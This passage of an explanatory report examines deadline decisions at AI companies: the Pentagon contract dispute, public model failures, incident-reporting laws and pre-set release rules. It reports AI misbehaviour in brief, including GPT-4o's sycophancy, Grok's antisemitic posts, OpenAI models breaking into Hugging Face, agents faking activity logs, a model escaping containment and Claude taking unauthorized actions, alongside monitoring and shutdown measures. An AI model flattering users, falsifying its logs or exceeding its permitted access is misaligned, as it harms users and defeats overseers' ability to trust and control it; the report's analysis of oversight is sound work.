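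By Monday 2 March, OpenAI had new wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with commercially acquired data. The department confirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement. Altman told staff in a memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed" to get the deal out on Friday. He said it had been trying to calm the dispute and avoid a much worse outcome, but that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. PC Gamer quotes him calling it a good learning experience for "higher-stakes decisions in the future".

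Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the new wording on surveillance a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. The contract forbids OpenAI's system from directing weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control, and the department writes its own policy. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, and the wording it published does give a date for the main weapons directive. OpenAI also argued that autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't allow.

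Hegseth's ultimatum applied to Anthropic, and the public evidence shows no deadline that required OpenAI to sign on Friday night. OpenAI seems to have acted on Anthropic's deadline in the hope of calming the dispute, but signing quickly did little to calm it, since the formal designation followed four days later. The haste also damaged goodwill toward OpenAI. Many of its employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, one of its researchers said publicly that the deal had not been worth it, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store chart.

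### How a deadline works as a bargaining tool

Deadlines affect bargaining even when nobody makes a threat. In experiments that Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker published in 1988, a large share of agreements came in the last seconds before time ran out, because each side waited for the other to give way. If ending the talks hurts both sides equally, neither gains from the deadline itself. An ultimatum changes this by adding a penalty that falls on only one side.

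In *Getting to Yes* (1981), Roger Fisher and William Ury advised negotiators to judge every offer against the best they could do without an agreement. An ultimatum makes that alternative worse and shortens the time for finding out how much worse it is. For a company facing a sanction:

cost of refusing = value of the lost contract + chance that the sanction takes effect and lasts × cost of the sanction

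Suppose, with invented figures, that accepting the terms would cost a company $1 billion in lost staff and customers, while refusing would lose it a $200 million contract and risk a $3 billion sanction. If its leaders guess that the sanction has a 50% chance of lasting, refusing has an expected cost of $1.7 billion and they should accept. If lawyers with a week to work conclude that the chance is 20%, the expected cost falls to $800 million and they should refuse. A three-day limit can therefore change the decision, because the company has to act on its first guess. With a week, Anthropic might have learned that Hegseth had no legal power to bar contractors from all business with the company, as the government later conceded, though it still would not have known how its case would end.

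The calculation leaves out the possibility that giving in will not end the threat. Lin concluded from a later government filing that Anthropic could not have avoided the sanctions by accepting the terms on 27 February, because officials said they feared it might secretly alter its models whatever the contract required. Parnell's public offer had implied that accepting would be enough. Anyone who receives an ultimatum should ask exactly what will stop if they agree, and try to get the answer in writing.

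A deadline also limits the choices of the person who sets it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a threat becomes more believable when the person making it can no longer back down. Hegseth had named an hour, and letting it pass would have made him look weak. He announced the designation on Friday, but the memo that justified it is dated the following Monday. The law Lin was applying required a risk assessment, a written finding and a check for milder measures first. The department later admitted procedural errors, which contributed to its loss in her court.

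How much a deadline hurt each party seems to have depended on what it had settled before the clock started:

| Party | Position beforehand | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Altman must go, with no public case for it | A company that most of its staff might leave | Altman back in five days |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Keep access to OpenAI's people and technology | Employ them itself | Partnership intact |
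| Anthropic, 2026 | Two limits on military use | Hand over to another supplier, and go to court | Limits kept; one designation still stands |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Three limits, but unfinished wording | Decline to sign that night | Contract amended within three days |

The two parties with a settled position and an acceptable fallback, Microsoft and Anthropic, kept what they cared about most, though Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Anthropic could also afford to refuse because it had many other customers. A young company with one large government contract might have gone bankrupt by refusing. The pattern fits what negotiators have long taught, but four parties in two disputes are too few to prove a rule.

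### What to do when hours remain

The following steps draw on both cases, though the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

1. Write down the limits before anyone sets a deadline, with the reason for each and what the company will do if it loses the deal. This step has the best support. Anthropic had argued over the same two limits for months, so it did not have to work out its principles between Tuesday and Friday. A short list is easier to defend, and Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions. The board at OpenAI had reached a decision but had not prepared the explanation or secured the support it needed to keep it.

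2. Ask for more time in writing, naming a new date and what will be finished by then. This is an inference, since neither case offers a clear example of a written request that succeeded or failed. But both cases suggest that deadlines can be softer than they sound. Altman's supporters were still negotiating long after their Saturday deadline for the board had passed, and Michael was still sending drafts five days after his department's. A written request also leaves a record of who insisted on the date. Lin relied heavily on the parties' emails when she judged their motives.

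3. Separate what must be settled tonight from what can wait. On 27 February Anthropic had to say yes or no, and it had already done so. Amodei did not have to send his staff an angry memo about OpenAI and the Pentagon within hours of the sanctions. It leaked on 4 March, he apologised the next day for its tone, and the government's lawyers later cited it in court. OpenAI could have told the Pentagon on Friday that it wanted an agreement and finished the surveillance clause on Monday. It is less certain that OpenAI's board could have suspended Altman while it investigated, since a suspension might have set off the same revolt.

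4. Prefer terms that the company can undo. Microsoft's offer to hire Altman is a good example, because it calmed investors without preventing his return to OpenAI, and he never took up the job. For a contract, the technical arrangements may matter more than the wording. Anthropic could not enforce its limits once Claude was on the department's systems, but a company that runs the model in its own cloud can update the filters or end the service. The customer will see the same control as a risk, as the appeals court did, so the company should offer a notice period long enough to protect operations already under way. The cases support this step only in part. OpenAI was able to amend its contract because the Pentagon agreed, and a customer with less need of a new supplier might have refused.

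5. Set a review date before signing, and give the review to someone who did not negotiate the deal. This too is an inference. OpenAI did reopen its contract within three days, but under public criticism and not because anybody had planned to. A clause that obliges both sides to meet again after 30 days would let them correct a mistake without either having to admit to one. The company should also read its own side of the agreement again the next morning, before it publishes anything, and compare it line by line with the limits it wrote down in the first step.

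## Correcting a failure while the news is running

When a model already in use fails in public, it keeps answering people while staff look for the fault and reporters ask for a statement. The company can't refuse this deadline as it could refuse to sign an ultimatum. Within hours, it has to decide whether to withdraw the model, restrict it or leave it running, what to say before anyone knows the cause, and whom to notify. OpenAI faced these decisions in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, which it had launched the year before, and it later published enough for outsiders to follow what happened from the release review onwards.

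### An update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Staff test many small changes to post-training separately, combine them in one model and review the result. One change in April added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, to the scores that steer reinforcement learning.

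OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, so OpenAI saw a possible danger to users' mental health as well as an annoyance.

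Most of the review went well. The automated tests of ability and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it.

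Some of OpenAI's own experts in model behaviour, who spend a lot of time talking to each new version before launch, thought this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh good figures against a concern that nobody could measure. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured whether users liked the model's answers, and training had already rewarded the model partly for answers that users rated highly. A model that had learned to please people would do well on such a test whether or not its answers were good for them. Only the expert testers in the review were judging something other than whether users liked the answers.

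OpenAI did not mention an outside deadline for this launch. The time pressure began once the update was in use.

### From complaints to rollback

OpenAI started sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It had not announced the change, because it expected users to notice little difference. Staff watched feedback and usage over the weekend, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the written instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. According to The Decoder (2025), Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

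Changing the prompt before rolling back the model was sensible. The new prompt was a crude fix, since it only instructed the model against behavior it had learned in training, but engineers could apply it in hours and remove it just as easily. It reduced the harm while they prepared the slower rollback. They could also roll back before finding the cause, because the trouble had begun with a known update and an earlier version was available.

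Other people were already offering explanations. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompt before and after the rollback, and pointed to changes that might have caused the flattery. OpenAI itself attributed the flattery to training. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, noted that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, had a whole section against sycophancy, a criticism that applied whatever the cause.

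### Two explanations within a week

By 30 April OpenAI had published a first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little thought about how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin" and mentioned that several journalists had already been in touch about the story. On 2 May OpenAI published the much longer account that described the review and the testers' doubts. Willison compared it to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

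OpenAI's first explanation was true but incomplete. In its second account, OpenAI still gave user feedback as part of the cause, but as one of several changes. Anyone who read only the first post would have thought the flattery had surprised OpenAI, though some of its testers had sensed a problem before the launch. A company can fairly leave out a cause it is still investigating, but it has less excuse for leaving out a warning that its decision-makers had weighed a week earlier.

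OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to the required tests for updates, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The public evidence that OpenAI kept these promises is partial. Its system card for GPT-5, in August 2025, reported results from sycophancy tests. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. That fits the promise to let behaviour block a launch, though in that case test results showed the problem. The hardest promise to keep is to stop a launch when experienced testers are uneasy but the figures look fine. Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI keeps it, since companies seldom announce the updates they decided against.

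### Gemini's images of people

Google had no earlier version to restore when its chatbot, Gemini, began generating inaccurate historical images in February 2024. The company had recently added an image generation feature and tuned it to show people of various ethnicities, which it did even in historical scenes where this was plainly wrong. Users began to notice problems shortly after the launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

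Google acted about three weeks after the launch, in the week the images went viral. It first promised to fix the feature (Engadget, *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*), then stopped Gemini generating any images of people on Thursday 22 February. On Friday, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) attributed the failure to tuning that had not allowed for requests that should not produce a range of people, and to the model becoming so cautious that it refused harmless requests.

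Switching off the feature was cruder than OpenAI's rollback because users lost ordinary pictures, such as someone walking a dog, along with the faulty ones. But until Google had a fix, it could only offer faulty images or none. A restriction that takes minutes to apply can last for months. Google promised extensive testing before the feature returned, and began restoring images of people in late August, starting with paying users.

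Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained what the model had done wrong but not how the fault got past Google's pre-launch checks. But he avoided a common mistake in first statements by declining to promise that Gemini would never embarrass the company again.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the software behind it. By the next day Grok was praising Hitler, posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's later statement that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours. That puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m., between three and nine hours after staff noticed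 the replies.

The public got three explanations in four days. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that at about 3 p.m. Pacific time Grok itself posted that an "earlier model iteration" was to blame. A chatbot that has just malfunctioned is a poor source for such an explanation, because it can generate a confident answer without any information from the investigation. On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Late on Friday 11 July, xAI said that the update had accidentally restored old instructions. Engineers had tested parts of these separately and found three passages responsible. In effect, the passages instructed Grok not to fear offending people, to match the tone of the posts it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

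Musk's explanation was only partly right. Grok had echoed extremist users, but he left out that xAI's own instructions had made it do so, and some of the replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for. The company's fuller account also deserves some caution. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had openly told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That instruction was so close to one of the old ones that an outsider can't tell how much of the failure was an accident.

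xAI had already made promises after a failure in May, when someone changed Grok's instructions without permission and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. The company said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review. In July the bad instructions arrived through a software update. A promise that covers only the way the last failure happened leaves other ways open.

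xAI also released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, as it had planned before the failure. Its full account of what had gone wrong came two days after that launch, so nobody outside the company could know on the day whether the new model had the same problem.

### What publicity speeds up

| | GPT-4o, 2025 | Gemini, 2024 | Grok, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the first fix | About three days | About three weeks | 16 hours |
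| First fix | A new system prompt | No images of people | No replies |
| What came back | The earlier model, about a day after the rollback began | The feature, after six months | The replies, within days |
| What nobody could undo | Advice that people had already followed | Images already shared | Posts already read and copied |
| First public explanation | True, but silent about the testers' doubts | Silent about testing before launch | Replaced within three days |

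Anyone could see that Grok's replies were unacceptable, but flattery becomes obvious only over many conversations, so the times don't measure the companies' relative skill.

In two of the cases, public complaints seem to have prompted a correction that earlier warnings had not. OpenAI launched despite its testers' unease, then reversed itself after a weekend of feedback from users. Google switched off the images only once they had become a news story, although users had noticed faults soon after the launch. Both companies were also watching their own data and might have acted anyway. But a manager who can privately overrule a few uneasy testers cannot do the same to thousands of users posting screenshots.

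Publicity also encourages quick answers over correct ones. Google promised a repair before deciding to switch the feature off, and Musk named a cause two days before xAI reported the results of its investigation. News coverage is also a poor guide to severity. A ridiculous picture spreads within hours, while a model that occasionally gives dangerous medical advice in private chats may attract no attention, so staff who rank problems by press attention will fix the picture first.

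Saying too little causes a different problem. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an automated attacker had broken into its systems, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had done it, KQED reported. Executives at other AI companies demanded details. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions because the investigation was still going on, and the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was right not to guess at the cause, and it later published a report. But because it gave no date for the next update, people could not tell whether it was being careful or evasive.

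### Legal deadlines for incomplete knowledge

Journalists usually want to know why something happened, but legislators who set reporting deadlines have mostly required less from companies at first, because investigations take longer than a few days. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. A developer that learns more may file an amended report.

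New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). The European Union's code of practice, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets different limits for different kinds of harm.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
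|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary code; EU can enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026 |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that one has occurred | When it becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| First report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
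| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate limit |
| Later reports | Amended report allowed | Amended report allowed | Update at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

The European code makes the most allowance for missing facts. A company reports even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. It records which facts are still missing and can leave the root-cause analysis for a later report. It must then supply what it learns, whereas the two American laws make corrections optional. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which gives lawyers less reason to hold one back.

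Suppose staff learn at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 January 2027 that their model probably took part in a serious cyberattack, and that the attack qualifies under all three sets of rules. The New York report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, the European one on Saturday 9 January and the Californian one on Tuesday 19 January. If they file the European report that Saturday and the incident is still unresolved, the first update is due by 6 February. If they resolve it on 15 February, the final report is due by 16 April. One short factual account, written in the first three days, could be the basis for all three initial reports.

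Many public failures would not qualify under the American state laws. New York's law covers, for example, a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Flattering answers, wrong pictures and antisemitic posts would ordinarily fall far short of that. The European code is broader, since it includes serious harm to mental health and violations of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

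Even the attack on Hugging Face may have fallen outside the American rules. The Institute for Law & AI considered it "far from clear" that the laws required a report. The New York definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, even if nobody is injured. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so a lawyer could argue either way. The European five-day reporting limit for cyberattacks applies more easily to the incident. Mission Local reported that OpenAI has since called for strengthening SB 53.

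Nobody outside the authorities can yet tell how well the deadlines work. California keeps the reports confidential, and its first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). In Europe, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed the code, X has signed only the chapter that contains the reporting rules, and Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission can now fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules in the AI Act itself.

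### The first hour, day and week

The following order of work draws on these cases and on the reporting rules, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

In the first hour, one person with the authority to withdraw the model should take charge and focus on whether the harm is growing rather than on the news coverage. If people may get hurt and an earlier version exists, engineers should start the rollback before they know the cause, and apply a quick restriction, such as a new prompt or a blocked feature, until the rollback finishes. If there is no sound earlier version, they should switch off the smallest part that contains the fault. They can leave the model running if the failure is merely embarrassing and a hasty change might break something more important. They should copy the logs and the faulty instructions before changing anything, and write down when staff first knew, because the legal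 deadlines count from about then. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for alarms in its research systems is a useful model for cases where nobody can decide.

By the end of the first day, the company should publish a short statement of what users saw, what it has switched off or restored, what it does not yet know and when it will next report. The statement should not name a cause, and the chatbot should not write it. Staff should tell people who may have been harmed, any outside organisation the model attacked, and business customers whose products depend on the model, before they read about the incident in the news. Lawyers should check the 24-hour and 72-hour limits even if they expect the incident not to qualify. Testers should confirm that the fix works on the conversations that first exposed the fault, and search the logs for similar cases that no one has complained about.

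During the first week, someone who did not approve the release should write the fuller account, including any warning staff gave before launch and why the company overruled it. The same person should openly correct the first statement if it was wrong, and send the new facts to any authority that has received a report. If another launch is scheduled for that week, testers should check the new model for the same fault before the company confirms the date. The company should assign each promised change an owner and set a date, perhaps three months later, to publish whether it has made the change.

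## Writing rules that decide when time runs out

A company can make some of its hardest last-minute decisions weeks earlier by writing down how it will respond to a particular result. Before testing GPT-4o, OpenAI had chosen an older model to launch instead if the results were alarming. A rule like this has to work for people who are tired, disagree with each other, and may not have been present when someone wrote it.

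### The parts of a rule

A trigger is an observable event or result, named in advance, that activates a rule. "If the model seems unsafe" is a poor trigger because two people can read the same test result and disagree about whether it applies. "If the model deletes a protected file in any test run" and "if the biology report has not arrived by noon on Friday" are much better.

| Part | Wording that invites an argument | Wording that people can apply at midnight |
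|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious safety concerns" | "Any run in which the model deletes a protected file" |
| Evidence required | "Adequate testing" | "Every test on the list, finished, on the version to be released" |
| Default | None | "No signed approval by 8 a.m. means no release" |
| Minimum hold | "A short pause" | "At least 72 hours, then until a retest passes" |
| Who may stop | "Leadership" | "Any one of three named people, acting alone" |
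| Who may grant an exception | "Management, at its discretion" | "The chief executive and the chair of the board's safety committee, together" |
| Record of exceptions | "Document the decision" | "Reasons and objections reach the whole board within 24 hours" |

The evidence requirement determines which side has to prove its case. Challenger would have stayed on the ground if those who wanted to launch had been required to prove that it was safe.

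A minimum hold can last for a fixed time or until someone meets a condition. When a fixed time runs out, staff may go ahead even if they have learned nothing. If a condition is loose, people under pressure can declare it met. After OpenAI paused training again in September 2026, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). Others can't easily check whether OpenAI is confident. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that summer, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A rule can combine the two kinds of hold by setting a fixed minimum time followed by a written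 condition.

Stopping a release should be easier than overriding the stop, because a mistaken stop usually means a few days' delay, while a mistaken override can release a dangerous model. A sensible rule lets one person stop a release but requires two people to override the stop, one of whom has no responsibility for the launch.

The history of the space shuttle shows why recording exceptions matters. In July 1985, after an O-ring had failed to seal, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials who approved Challenger's last flight knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. If only the person who grants exceptions sees the record of them, nobody else can learn from it that exceptions have become routine.

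### Why the default matters most

The default is the only part of a rule that takes effect without anyone acting. A tester has to report the trigger, and a manager has to read the report and act on it, but the default applies even if the tester's message goes unread, the manager is on a plane and the meeting ends in disagreement. All of these problems become more likely as time runs short, and White's experiments suggest that hurried people also rely more heavily on defaults.

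The default also affects how people behave before the deadline. If a model launches unless someone objects, people who want to launch it can get their way by prolonging the discussion until the deadline. A rule that requires approval instead gives them a reason to get the tests finished early and to answer the testers' questions.

Suppose there is a 25% chance of a serious flaw after a worrying result. As in the earlier example, releasing the flaw would cost $2 billion, and each day of delay would cost $10 million. Releasing by default then carries $500 million of expected harm, so delaying release by a day is worth the cost if it gives the team at least a 2% chance of preventing that harm.

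A good default is the option that does less harm while people are still deciding and is easier to reverse afterwards. For an unreleased model, that is nearly always to wait. But if engineers have a repair ready for a flaw that attackers are already using, every hour without a decision leaves users exposed, so the repair should go out unless someone objects.

### If-then plans and crisis checklists

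Psychologists have tested the simplest kind of advance rule on individuals. In an "implementation intention", a person with a goal adds a plan of the form "if this happens, then I will do that". Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) pooled 94 independent tests with more than 8,000 participants. On average, people who made such plans did 0.65 standard deviations better at reaching their goals, so the typical planner did better than about 74% of those without a plan. Gollwitzer and Sheeran think the plan helps because it makes the situation easier to notice and the response more automatic, which leaves people less to work out when the moment comes.

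A later review by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer covered 642 tests and found effect sizes from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on what the researchers measured. Most of this evidence concerns people pursuing personal goals, such as exercising or getting a medical check. Plans worked better for people who strongly wanted to reach the goal, which is a problem for a launch team that cares more about launching than about safety.

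In *A Self-Regulation Perspective on Hidden-Profile Problems* (2015), Lukas Thürmer, Frank Wieber and Gollwitzer tested a situation closer to a release meeting by giving groups a hidden-profile task like Bowman's. Some groups planned that when they were about to write down their choice, they would first review the advantages of the other options. These groups found the best option more often than groups with only the goal of deciding well. A release team could adopt almost the same plan: "When we are about to approve, we will first ask each tester for the best reason to wait."

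Checklists help teams in an emergency in a similar way. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest or massive bleeding. The teams had checklists for some crises, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the others. They missed 23% of the key life-saving steps without checklists and 6% with them, and every team did better with them. The staff were trained and already knew most of the steps, so the checklists mainly helped them remember under pressure.

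The trial measured whether teams followed the right steps, not whether patients survived, and the checklists listed those same steps. Merely issuing a checklist may also achieve little. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 Ontario hospitals that had introduced a safety checklist for routine surgery and found that the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. Arriaga's teams, by contrast, had a short introduction to their checklists and then used them in realistic crises. An AI company that wants its release rule to work should rehearse it at least once, with an invented bad result and the people who would be on duty.

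### Launch commit criteria

NASA's launch commit criteria show how a rule written in advance can hold despite a widely publicized launch date. The lightning criteria generally forbid a launch for 30 minutes after lightning strikes within 10 nautical miles of the pad or the flight path. The weather officer must have clear and convincing evidence that conditions satisfy every criterion, so the rocket does not launch if the instruments leave doubt.

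On 27 May 2020, two astronauts were waiting in a SpaceX capsule for the first crewed launch to orbit from American soil in nine years. President Trump had come to Florida to watch. The rocket had to leave at an exact minute to meet the International Space Station, so even a short delay would mean postponing the launch to another day. With less than 17 minutes left, the launch team called off the launch because the electric field in the air was too strong. The astronauts took off three days later.

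Nobody had to prove that lightning would strike the rocket or decide that afternoon how much risk a presidential visit was worth. The case was easier than most AI release decisions, though, because instruments could measure the danger directly and a second launch date was only days away.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have rules that halt trading for everyone at once. In the United States, trading in all shares halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The halts are meant to give investors time to find out what has happened. During the market panic of March 2020, the 7% halt took effect on four days.

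People may also hurry when they can see a halt coming. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 theoretical paper that traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell before it, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the "magnet effect".

The effect seems to have been severe in China. From the start of 2016, trading there stopped for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On the first trading day, 4 January, the index fell 5%, and about seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the whole session lasted about half an hour, including the halt, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, presents a model in which prices swing more as a halt approaches and the halt becomes more likely.

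In America, by contrast, a working group of exchanges and trading firms examined the four halts of March 2020 and found no significant magnet effect. This may be partly because the American limits are further apart than China's were, but Chinese investors might have sold heavily that week under any rule.

An AI company could also create a magnet effect. If staff know that a new hold applies to every release from 1 April, they may rush a model out in late March. If a score of 50 triggers a month of extra work, a team may stop improving its test methods once the model has scored 48. Companies can reduce the temptation by applying a new rule at once, including to releases already scheduled, and by assigning the testing to people who gain nothing from a low score.

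### Thresholds at the AI companies

The companies' safety frameworks are also rules set in advance, on a larger scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks and reports that they link test results to safeguards and set conditions for halting development and deployment.

OpenAI's framework committed the company by default to pausing development of any model that reached its Critical threshold, to allow time for more safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra and that it was slowing work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI therefore acted on doubt, much as NASA's weather officers do. A company that acts only on proof that a model has crossed a threshold has a reason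 not to look very hard for that proof.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company tests for them with "alert thresholds" set low enough to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model does reach one, Google may release it only after an internal body accepts a written case that the risk is low enough. An early alert is especially useful under time pressure, because work on safeguards starts before the launch date depends on them.

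Anthropic gave thresholds less weight when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), the revision also separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. An overall risk assessment can include evidence that no threshold covers, but it is harder to use as a deadline rule than a threshold because someone has to argue the whole case again each time.

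All three frameworks leave the company to judge its own results. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law under which developers of the most capable models would answer to a government agency with the authority to act on test results. Someone outside the company could then also stop a release.

### Thirty minutes, 14 days and 60 to 90 days

Three newer rules specify time more exactly than the frameworks do.

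| | OpenAI's alert rule | Anthropic's trial rule | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| What starts the clock | An alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary | The end of training of a model that advances the frontier | A new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities |
| What has to wait | The activity that set off the alert, unless staff clear it | Use of the model in research to make future models more capable | The same, at every company covered |
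| Length | 30 minutes to clear the alert | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Who decides | Safety, security and research teams | Anthropic | Lawmakers, with an agency able to lengthen the wait |

OpenAI announced its rule as part of a broader expansion of monitoring of its research systems. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and staff then have 30 minutes to clear it, so an hour may pass before anything stops. The rule is well designed in that it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue and leaves too little time for a long debate about motives.

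OpenAI wrote that the teams are "expected to pause", so the stop still requires a person to act, although press accounts make it sound more certain. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 staff acknowledged an alert within about 20 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A company should test its ability to stop a run as regularly as it tests the alarm.

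Anthropic imposed a 14-day rule on itself as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that for two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of later models. The rule does not delay releases to customers. Amodei wants to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

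Two weeks can be useful if staff spend them testing. At the earlier example's 500 runs a day, 14 days allow 7,000 runs and give a 97% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 2,000 runs. But the two weeks start only when training ends, so a company could technically comply with such a rule while using a late snapshot of the model for research before then. It could also avoid the rule by deciding that a model does not quite "advance the frontier". A stronger version would cover snapshots and let somebody outside the research team decide which models count.

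Amodei would like the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days initially, according to the passage quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop building more capable models, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if there are six more generations of models before people lose control, the rule gives a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. He also thinks Anthropic should adopt the longer wait without asking whether its rivals will.

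Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waiting periods into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and the 14-day wait by 37. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The figures are untested and come from a single forecasting model, but the reasoning about the previous AI model is sound even if the exact figures are wrong.

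These criticisms concern whether a short hold can slow the whole field, and it probably can't by much. But a 14-day hold is far better than none for catching a fault in one model before it does sensitive work, and a 60-day hold would include about 40 working days, twice the 20 that European rules suggest for outside tests. Amodei has a commercial reason to keep the voluntary hold short, since he believes the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would remove most of that reason, because every company it covered would have to wait equally long.

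### A rule for one release

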